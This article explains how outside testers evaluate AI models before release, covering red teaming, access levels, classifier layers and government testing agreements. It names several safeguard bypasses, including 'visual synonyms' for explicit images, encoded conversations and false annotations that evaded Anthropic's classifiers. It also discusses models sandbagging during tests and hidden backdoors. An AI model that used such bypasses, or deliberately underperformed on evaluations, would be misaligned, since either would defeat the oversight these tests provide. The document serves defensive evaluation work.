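# Testing AI Models Before Release: Preview Access, Developer Documentation and the Attacker's Point of View

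## How outside testing before a release works

Companies that build AI models test each new model before releasing it, and most large companies now also let some outsiders try it first. These outsiders may be academics, security firms, non-profit research groups or government institutes. They get preview access, which is permission to use a model, feature or safeguard before its public release, and they look for dangerous abilities, gaps in the protections and behaviour the company did not expect. The company can then fix a fault, delay the release, or release the model anyway and describe the problem publicly. Some testers also get special access, which is permission to use a version or setting that the public never gets, such as a model without its usual protections.

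Outside testers usually test more than a model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) distinguish models from systems in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper on how the developer of ChatGPT runs this work. A model is the trained algorithm that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus the software, hardware, data and interface around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

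The parts of a system that matter most to testers are its safeguards and its product features. Safeguards are everything a developer puts in place to prevent misuse: training the model to refuse some requests, filters, monitoring of how people use the service, and account bans. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate models that score inputs or outputs and can block them. The product features are browsing, which lets a model read web pages; tools, which let it run code or operate other software; and memory, which carries information from one conversation into the next.

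Testing one layer of a system can reveal very little about another. In DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, a language model reads the user's request first and either refuses it or rewrites it and passes it to the image model. Someone who tested only the image model would learn what pictures it can draw, but not whether the language model stops forbidden requests. A model's features also affect the risk. A chatbot's bad financial advice does harm only if somebody follows it, whereas a model with access to payment tools can make the purchase itself. Short tests reveal little about some safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, because these work across many conversations.

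### Four kinds of testing

Red teamers test a system by trying to make its safeguards fail, as an adversary would. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, for instance, found a category of "visual synonyms" that got sexually explicit images past the existing defences. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI strengthened those defences before it released the system.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives GPT-5 as an example. Before that release, outside groups used their own methods to test how well the model could hack, plan laboratory work and work alone on long tasks. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and one from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task a model can finish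 without help.

The biology and cybersecurity groups tested GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology exam even if it knows the subject well. If the groups had tested it only with safeguards, anyone who later found a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards) could use an ability nobody had measured. Several groups could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer, and used it to look for sandbagging, where a model detects a test and underperforms on purpose.

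Sometimes outsiders check the developer's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain. To find out whether a malicious actor could train the models further until they became seriously dangerous in biology or hacking, OpenAI carried out the malicious training itself, on a scale that needs infrastructure and expertise few organisations outside the big developers have. Over several weeks it then showed outside reviewers its methods and sample runs, and they recommended changes. OpenAI recorded the recommendations it adopted, in a paper and in the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards), and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. This kind of review can catch a badly designed experiment, but reviewers depend more on what the developer gives them than evaluators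 who can test the model themselves.

The last kind is probing by subject experts. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves, from start to finish. They used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, and scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI particularly wanted a check on its claims about novices, and the experts could identify the steps where the model gave real help and those where it only summarised. These scores are experts' estimates of what a beginner could do with the answers, and testing actual beginners would require a different and much more expensive study.

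The term "red teaming" is used inconsistently. In 2025 OpenAI distinguished red teaming, which it described as stress-testing specific safeguards, from expert probing. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had used "red teaming" for both, including scientists' assessments of how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. The 2023 US executive order on AI also used the term broadly, for structured efforts to find many kinds of flaws, including discriminatory outputs. So when a system card mentions "external red teaming", readers need details of the exercise to tell whether people attacked the safeguards for weeks or specialists asked the model difficult questions.

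### The stages of a campaign

OpenAI uses "campaign" to mean a single effort with a fixed scope, aimed at a particular model, system or issue. A campaign starts with OpenAI staff who have seen the early test results and have some idea of what new things the model might be able to do. They build a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm to whom, and write questions for each area they want examined. In cybersecurity, one question is whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, or lets less skilled people do it.

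Developers choose testers to suit the questions they want answered. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading pictures and bias, so it needed different testers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the campaign for o1, the company's first family of models trained to reason at length before answering. It covered resistance to jailbreaks, requests for help in planning real-world attacks, the natural sciences, and the models' ability to do AI research. Testers' languages and regional knowledge also matter, since someone who knows a country's politics will notice things that a chemist won't. As a model's answers in a field improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

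Next the company chooses which version of the model to give the testers. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, at several points in training. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards gives a first look at new abilities while there is still time to plan for them. But early checkpoints are awkward to use and often less capable than the finished model, and the findings may be obsolete by release. With a later version that has safeguards, testers can see what still gets through, though it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that the public product will have. The complete product is available only once the public can use it too, so a testing campaign often has to use more than one version.

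Then the testers need a way in and some guidance. Ahmad and colleagues list three kinds of interface:

- an API, a connection for software, through which testers can send prompts by script;
- the consumer product itself, which comes closest to what ordinary users will meet;
- a purpose-built platform that can show several answers side by side and ask set questions about them.

The choice of interface affects the findings. Testers tend to explore freely in a chat window, while a form guides them through set tasks and produces tidier data. The instructions may describe the model's known strengths and limits, existing safeguards, the risks the company most wants examined and how to record results. OpenAI often lets testers decide what to explore when it wants to discover new risks, but it may set the subject areas and threat models beforehand when it wants to examine a known risk.

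Testers write up what they find, usually in a set format that includes the prompt and the answer (or the whole conversation), a category, a risk rating, and notes explaining the rating. The notes matter because the people who later act on a finding may not share the tester's expertise. Faults are harder to record when they emerge only over a long conversation or when the model uses other software.

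The company then has to decide how to classify each finding. Some outputs clearly break its existing rules, but where no rule applies, it must write one or change how it wants the model to behave. Testers and the company sometimes disagree about what is acceptable, and the company makes the final decision. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, which is unsettling and creates a risk of fraud. OpenAI used the recordings to build safeguards, as well as tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voice.

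Human red teaming is slow and expensive, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning its findings into automated evaluations that a developer can rerun cheaply on later models. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 had exposed gaps in the handling of misleading, sexual and self-harm images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers'. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden one. In another case, testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read.

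An automated test of this sort is good at catching known faults that return, but much worse at finding new kinds of fault, which is one reason developers keep inviting people to test their systems. Developers also keep changing their systems after release, so the findings of even a thorough testing campaign may no longer apply a few months later.

### Who the testers are and how they get in

The oldest route is a personal invitation. OpenAI invites people with relevant knowledge and keeps a standing pool of them, the Red Teaming Network. It also uses academic groups and specialist firms. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 and published its results after OpenAI had reviewed them. Many of the best-known evaluators are neither academic nor commercial. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) covers METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small groups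 in a mostly non-profit field. Government institutes test models under agreements with the developers. Public contests with prizes are open to almost anyone, though the target is not always an unreleased model.

Open calls sit somewhere between the invitation and the contest. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for early use of the company's next frontier models. Applicants could propose new evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause significant harm. OpenAI encouraged them to pick scenarios that widely used models could not yet manage. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI described the programme as a complement to its formal safety testing and red teaming, so it looks closer to a research scheme than to a check on whether the model should be released.

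In all of these routes except some contests, testers can use an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes that the big companies can limit the independent firms' access or stop using their services. Testers usually sign confidentiality agreements as well. In a closer arrangement, an outside evaluator called an embedded assessor works inside the developer's organisation for a period. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 for the first phase of such work.

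### From GPT-4 to the CAISI agreements

OpenAI had outside experts testing DALL-E 2 in early 2022. In August of that year it began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. At that stage, the testing was a private arrangement between the company and people it had chosen.

Governments joined soon afterwards. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration sharply criticized regulation when it changed the name, but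 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center's core work of evaluating frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons stayed largely the same.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Government evaluators can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, though its count left out Meta. Participation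 was voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a scheme separate from these agreements, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, with NIST, CAISI's parent, in a consulting role, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director would both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for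 errors. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

Britain's access to unreleased models turned out to depend partly on Washington. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, including one that Microsoft announced alongside the CAISI deal. According to reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until a US review was done. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that he did not name all of them.

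By November 2026 CAISI had also changed, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its director had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politics shape its findings. The agency's account mentions no amendment or end to the May agreements, so they may well stand as signed. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Without those reports, the public has little way to learn what government testers find through the access the agreements provide.

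## What preview access lets testers examine that the public cannot

Outside testers can see a model earlier than the public, and they can see more of it. A company can grant either advantage without the other, but people often treat them as one thing because a single agreement frequently provides both.

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models in the form it intends to release. It provides more, such as a helpful-only model or confidential information, when an evaluation needs it. Assessors with the default version get early access, but they see nothing that customers won't see after release. By contrast, developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to let some outside evaluators use the version with the fewest protections after the model has gone on sale.

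Developers sometimes give selected organisations special access to a model they don't release to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cyber risks and offered it to around 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the US federal government. OpenAI offered a widely available version with strong safeguards, and a version more willing to help with hacking tasks for defenders in its Trusted Access program. Most of these organisations presumably want the model to protect their own systems, and having special access doesn't make them testers of its safeguards.

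Early access and fuller access to a model solve different problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that arise when evaluators get no access before release and have to use the commercial product. The product's safeguards hide how capable the model really is, limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics, and nobody outside the company can detect a dangerous ability until the public already has it. A developer could solve the first two problems after release by giving evaluators an unprotected version and a larger allowance of requests, but only early access solves the third.

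### What each version can show

Ahmad and colleagues set out the advantages and drawbacks of four versions that OpenAI might give to red teamers.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Which abilities are starting to appear, in time to influence the next rounds of training | Hard to use and often below the model's full ability; much less protected than the product; the company may have to prepare it specially |
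| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether protections inside the model, such as refusals, work; what later training has added to its abilities | Protections still differ from the product's |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether some of the system's protections, such as filters, also work | May lack enforcement of the usage rules and the means to detect and respond to misuse |
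| After release | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | Users already have it |

The unprotected version in the table is hard to use because it hasn't been through post-training, the later stage of training that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. But a helpful-only model has been through post-training, so it can be both unprotected and close to full ability. That makes it better for measuring what the finished model could do if someone misused it.

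A tester needs several checkpoints of the same model to see whether an ability grew gradually or appeared between two of them, and whether safety training later removed a bad behaviour.

### Is the model unable, or unwilling?

When a model gives a useless answer to a dangerous question, the public often can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, is refusing, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A helpful-only model refuses much less often, so if it also fails, lack of knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. Under the Code, a developer's report on a new model has to compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Outsiders who don't have an unprotected version can check only the risks with safeguards in place.

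A poor result from a helpful-only model still doesn't prove that it is harmless. As Charnock and colleagues point out, testers can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the results depend on how skilfully they prompt the model. The EU Code therefore calls for evaluators to match the skills of the relevant attackers and give the model the tools it would have in use. A biology test that allows one plain question per task, with no tools, may underestimate what a patient user could get from the model.

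Sandbagging may show up in the chain of thought. If the reasoning reaches a correct answer and then includes a plan to give a wrong one, a tester has strong evidence that the score is too low. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, and the Code mentions such "unfaithful" reasoning as an undesirable result of some training data. So testers can rely more on a chain of thought that shows sandbagging than on one that shows no sign of it.

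Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on examples they choose. A small amount of extra training can reveal abilities that prompts miss. It also lets testers see what a customer with fine-tuning access could do. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable for models that people can download and for those that customers can fine-tune through an API, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. If no customer can retrain the model, fine-tuning still gives a better estimate of the upper limit of its abilities, but it doesn't reproduce something customers can do.

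### Taking the safeguards apart

When a finished product refuses a harmful request, the tester usually can't tell which safeguard stopped it. The input classifier may have blocked the request before the model saw it, the model may have refused, or the model may have written a full answer that the output classifier caught. The company needs to know which, because a product that depends entirely on its output classifier is less secure than one with three working safeguards.

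Preview access can let testers switch the filters off one at a time to see what each part of the system does. With the input classifier off, they can see how the model responds to requests that the classifier would normally block. Testing the output classifier takes more preparation because testers need harmful text to run through it. A well-trained model won't write that text, but a helpful-only model can.

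Preview access can also let testers see classifier scores. A public user learns only whether a filter blocked something, but the filter usually works by producing a number and comparing it with a threshold. If a filter blocks anything above 0.8, a slightly lower threshold would have stopped a harmful request that scores 0.79. A harmful request that scores 0.05 is so far below the threshold that the classifier probably needs new training data to catch it. A test that records only passes and blocks would count these two failures as the same.

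Account bans can interfere with testing. A red teamer who sends hundreds of harmful requests behaves like the people bans are supposed to stop, so a company that enforces its usual rules may end the test after the first few attempts. If the company suspends the bans, the tester can finish measuring the filters, but the results will overstate the risk from attackers who would have been banned along the way, and someone has to test enforcement separately. For evaluations after release, the Code's signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators who follow certain rules, which would presumably cover a ban for testing.

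Government institutes have had some of the deepest access of this kind. Between May and August 2025, Britain's AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it access to unreleased safeguard prototypes, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and internal monitoring models, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several successive versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic uses these classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks. Access to successive versions lets testers check whether a fix worked or just moved the weakness somewhere else.

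Anthropic says the collaboration produced findings that strengthened its defences, and UK AISI has said that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. Both have an interest in the arrangement continuing, so their praise is modest evidence of its value. The statistical case for testing safeguards separately is easier to check.

### An example with three layers

A hypothetical product has an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, and an output classifier. The layers let through 10%, 5% and 4% of a fixed set of harmful requests when tested separately. A request does harm only if it passes all three.

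If the layers fail independently, the fraction of requests that passes all three is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A tester who makes 500 attempts on the finished product should expect 0.1 successes and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would only show, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is below about 0.6%, which is 30 times the actual rate. The tester would need about 15,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

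With 500 attempts on each layer, the same tester would see about 50 requests pass the input classifier, 25 get an answer from the model, and 20 pass the output classifier, enough to estimate each rate to within two or three percentage points. If an update raised one layer's rate from, say, 5% to 15%, the tester would notice immediately. On the finished product, the overall rate would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000, and another 500 attempts would probably still produce no successes.

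But multiplying the three rates is only valid if the layers fail independently, which is doubtful. All three may have been trained on similar examples of harmful requests, so a request disguised as something innocent may get past all of them. In the worst case, every request that gets past the strictest layer also gets past the other two, and 4% of harmful requests pass. That is 200 times the rate for independent layers, even though each layer's own failure rate is the same in both cases.

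The table adds an intermediate case, in which 10% of requests pass the first layer, 20% of those pass the second, and 25% of those pass the third.

| How the layers fail | Requests that pass all three | Expected successes in 500 attempts | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 0.1 | about 90% |
| With some overlap | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 2.5 | about 8% |
| On the same requests | 4% (1 in 25) | 20 | practically zero |

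The 500 attempts on the finished product can't measure a very low pass rate, but they would almost certainly expose a complete overlap, which separate tests of the three layers could miss.

A careful tester can reduce the problem by sending the same requests to every layer and recording which ones get through each. This reveals blind spots the layers share, but not faults in how the company has connected them, such as a filter that checks typed messages but not the text of an uploaded file. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system from a part examined in isolation. Component tests are good at finding which layer is weak and how weak it is, but they can't replace a test of the complete product.

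### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Nearly everything described so far, apart from fine-tuning and classifier scores, counts as black-box access in Charnock and colleagues' proposed classification. The terms describe how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see or change, whichever version of the model it is. Access to a helpful-only model with its filters off goes far beyond what the public gets, but it is still black-box access because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs.

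| Depth | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers; compare checkpoints; use a helpful-only version; read the raw chain of thought; switch input and output classifiers on and off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the tester's own data; change how it chooses each word; see the probabilities behind its choices; observe how it encodes inputs, and some of its internal activity; see how the classifiers respond |
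| White-box | See and change all of its internal activity; fine-tune it towards a goal that the tester defines mathematically; inspect and test the classifiers separately from the model |

Preview access can let testers see the probabilities behind a model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The user sees only the selected token. Suppose a test asks for a one-token answer, yes or no, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the dangerous one. A black-box tester would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read the probabilities would see that 1 in 1,000 chance on the first try. The advantage is smaller for long answers, because the tester still has to generate and read them,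 but Charnock and colleagues expect such access to give more precise results from fewer samples.

White-box access includes a model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that accompany lying. Gradients show how a small change to the model's internal numbers would change its output. With both, a tester can search for weaknesses by calculation instead of guessing at wording, and can alter the activations directly to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Some faults are very hard to find otherwise. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, so a black-box tester who never types the trigger will never see it.

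Most of the evidence for these methods comes from openly available models, which researchers can examine freely. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Deeper access also carries security risks, including a greater chance that someone copies the model. The case for white-box access is strong in principle, but closed models differ from open ones, so a pilot with a closed model would be very valuable.

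### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three aspects of access: how deeply a tester can look into the model, how much information the tester gets, and how much time the evaluation is allowed. They grade information as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and it covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal tests and its safeguards.

Model access, information and time affect each other. Detailed documents are of little use to a tester with three days to read them. Access to probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because the tester needs fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that one aspect can't fully replace another, since a black-box tester with the complete training data and a description of the model's intended behaviour may still miss a backdoor.

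They combine the three aspects into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
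| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model chooses words, probabilities and classifier responses | Adds detail on tools, settings and the company's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Adds full white-box access | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Major jumps in ability, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation |

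The levels are useful as a shared vocabulary because a phrase like "external testers had pre-release access" could describe almost any arrangement. From "AL1, except that testers had one week", a reader can see what was missing. Companies can also choose different levels for different aspects of access. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies, since existing technical and legal protections can deal with most of its risks.

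The labels are inconsistent. AL2 officially means "substantial" information, but its requirements on training data are the same as AL1's, because Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had disclosed more. AL1's "minimal" information includes the design and measured performance of the filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as substantial. Anyone using the levels in a contract would do better to list the individual items.

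Brundage and colleagues propose a second scale with confusingly similar names, AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of whole companies. The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, which depends partly on access and partly on how far the auditors have to take the company's word. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Good access on the Charnock scale doesn't guarantee a high assurance level, because an evaluator with excellent access to one model might still be unable to say much about the company's security or its internal use of AI.

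### What counts as "appropriate" in the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Under that chapter, teams evaluating a model must have "adequate access" to it, which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators. Developers must involve these evaluators before release, with exceptions such as when a new model is no riskier than one already assessed or when an early search finds no one qualified.

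The Code names nearly every form of access in this section but leaves the developer to decide which ones are appropriate. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A measure can meet that definition through best practice (what developers already accept as the best available), the state of the art (which goes beyond best practice), or something more innovative still.

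Charnock and colleagues match their levels to these terms, with AL1 corresponding to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to the more innovative methods. They justify AL1 partly by analogy with the Code's requirement that developers give some evaluators unprotected versions and chains of thought after release. The security risks of giving this access before release are similar, they argue, so evaluators should probably get it then too. They support AL2 with precedents. Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, control over sampling and access to probabilities, and have shown classifier scores to the government institutes. They knew of no company that had gone as far as AL3.

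This mapping is Charnock and colleagues' own proposal, as the Code contains no access levels. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could judge current practice only from public information. They add that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

The match between AL1 and "best practice" looks weakest. The Code defines best practice as what developers generally accept as the best method, yet AL1 asks for at least 20 business days, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. AL1 is closer to what the Code seems to require than to what companies do. The Code's introduction also undermines the idea of AL1 as a normal minimum, because it has signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less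 advanced. If AL2 is the state of the art, it should be the usual level for a powerful new model, with AL1 for the easy cases. Charnock and colleagues' suggestions about where each level might suit also support this.

What counts as "appropriate" access also depends on the purpose of the test, so no fixed level can fully define it. A tester checking whether a filter misses requests in Welsh may need only many such requests and the filter's scores for them. Testing whether a model hides an ability during tests may require access to its activations as well as its chain of thought. A developer could refuse access to activations in the first case and still comply with the Code, but that refusal would be much harder to defend in the second.

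## What the developer's documentation tells a tester

A tester with good access to a system can see what it does, but needs developer documentation to know what it's supposed to do and which part is supposed to do it. Developer documentation here means anything the developer has written about its own system. Some of it is public, so attackers can read it too. The rest is confidential, and what a company shares with testers would help an attacker if it leaked.

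### What each document reveals

| Document | Who normally sees it | What a tester can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature manual | The public | What a feature takes in, what it can reach and what it gives back |
| Usage policy | The public in outline, staff in detail | Which requests the system should refuse |
| System card | The public, from release | Which risks the company tested for, some of the results, and which safeguards it relies on |
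| Safeguard architecture | Staff | Which filters and monitors exist, in what order they run, and what each one can read |
| Filter thresholds | Staff | How high a score must be before a filter blocks something |
| List of known faults | Mostly staff | Which attacks have worked, and which faults remain |
| Internal test results | Staff, apart from published summaries | How well the company believes its safeguards work, and what it hasn't tested |

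Even a plain manual can give a tester a good idea of what to try first. A tester who reads that an assistant can read web pages and send email, for example, knows that text written by strangers can reach the model and that the model can send information out.

System cards are of limited help to testers before a release. Developers usually publish them on release day and include the outside testers' findings, so a tester with preview access may have only the card for the previous model.

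A filter threshold is little use without the scores. The list of known faults is probably the most valuable item in the table for both testers and attackers. With it, testers can avoid rediscovering old problems and spend their time checking whether the fixes also work on variations.

### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues tie their three levels of information to a company's priorities. A company that cares most about preventing leaks would share the minimal set, and one that cares most about accurate evaluations would share the comprehensive set.

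The table below gives their levels for safeguards and for deployment settings, the ways a company has set up the model for use. Each level adds to the one above it. The system prompt is the standing text a developer puts before every conversation. Scaffolding is software that builds prompts for a model and runs the model repeatedly so it can work through a long task.

| Level | Deployment settings | Safeguards |
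|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The system prompt; the model's permissions, tools and scaffolds | A list of the safeguards in place; the types of incident the company tracks, and known vulnerabilities |
| Substantial | Non-public configurations for tools, data access and connected applications; settings that control how the model chooses words | The design of filters, monitors and refusal rules; their measured performance; filter thresholds; methods for keeping the chain of thought faithful |
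| Comprehensive | The design of the scaffolding, including how it filters text from outside sources | Direct access to the filters and monitors; the data used to train refusals, including attack prompts; internal rules such as which employees can use what |

Even minimal information can prevent mistakes. If the system prompt includes an instruction to avoid a dangerous subject, a tester who hasn't seen it could easily report that the model lacks ability in that subject.

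Charnock and colleagues classify filter thresholds inconsistently. Their overview lists thresholds as substantial, but their discussion also counts them as comprehensive, and their Access Levels don't include them until AL3. This inconsistency is another reason for a contract to list items one by one.

The comprehensive level carries the greatest risk. If stolen, the attack prompts a company uses to train refusals would give the thief a ready-made list of attacks to try. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators view such material for a limited time, in a controlled environment that records what they open.

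### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the British and American government institutes. The accounts describe the two best-documented cases of outside testers getting confidential information about an AI company's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the company's protections against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI had access to unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chain of thought of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. It could also have some safeguards and account enforcement switched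 off.

The policy guidance is the only conventional document, though OpenAI adds that AISI also received details of how the safeguards were designed. The monitors' chain of thought served a similar purpose. When a monitor lets a harmful request through, its reasoning may show whether it misread the request or understood it and judged it harmless. These failures need different fixes, but a tester who sees only the monitor's decision can't tell them apart.

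The AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week, without a fixed schedule. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI also responded to AISI's findings by building special configurations for further tests.

The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to extra training for classifiers. OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation.

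According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing it triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the changes, so an outsider can't tell how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI also acknowledged that real attackers wouldn't have had AISI's access.

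### Anthropic's classifiers

UK AISI and CAISI both tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and here documents played a larger part. Anthropic gave the government testers:

- details of its safeguard architecture;
- vulnerabilities it had already documented;
- its safeguards reports;
- detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating answers.

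On the scale above, the architecture details alone go beyond minimal disclosure. Anthropic shared all this so that the testers would concentrate on the areas where a weakness would matter most rather than search blindly.

The testers also had direct access to classifier scores and to models with every degree of protection. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

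Testers found several weaknesses, and Anthropic addressed some of them individually. For example, false annotations in the text could prevent detection in early versions of the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this weakness.

Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture in response to a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a form its standard detection methods missed. It treated the jailbreak as one example of a whole class of vulnerability. There are many ways to encode a text, so if Anthropic had only taught its classifiers to recognise that encoding, an attacker could presumably have switched to another, and Anthropic would have had to patch each in turn. Its account doesn't describe the new design or give figures for how well it works.

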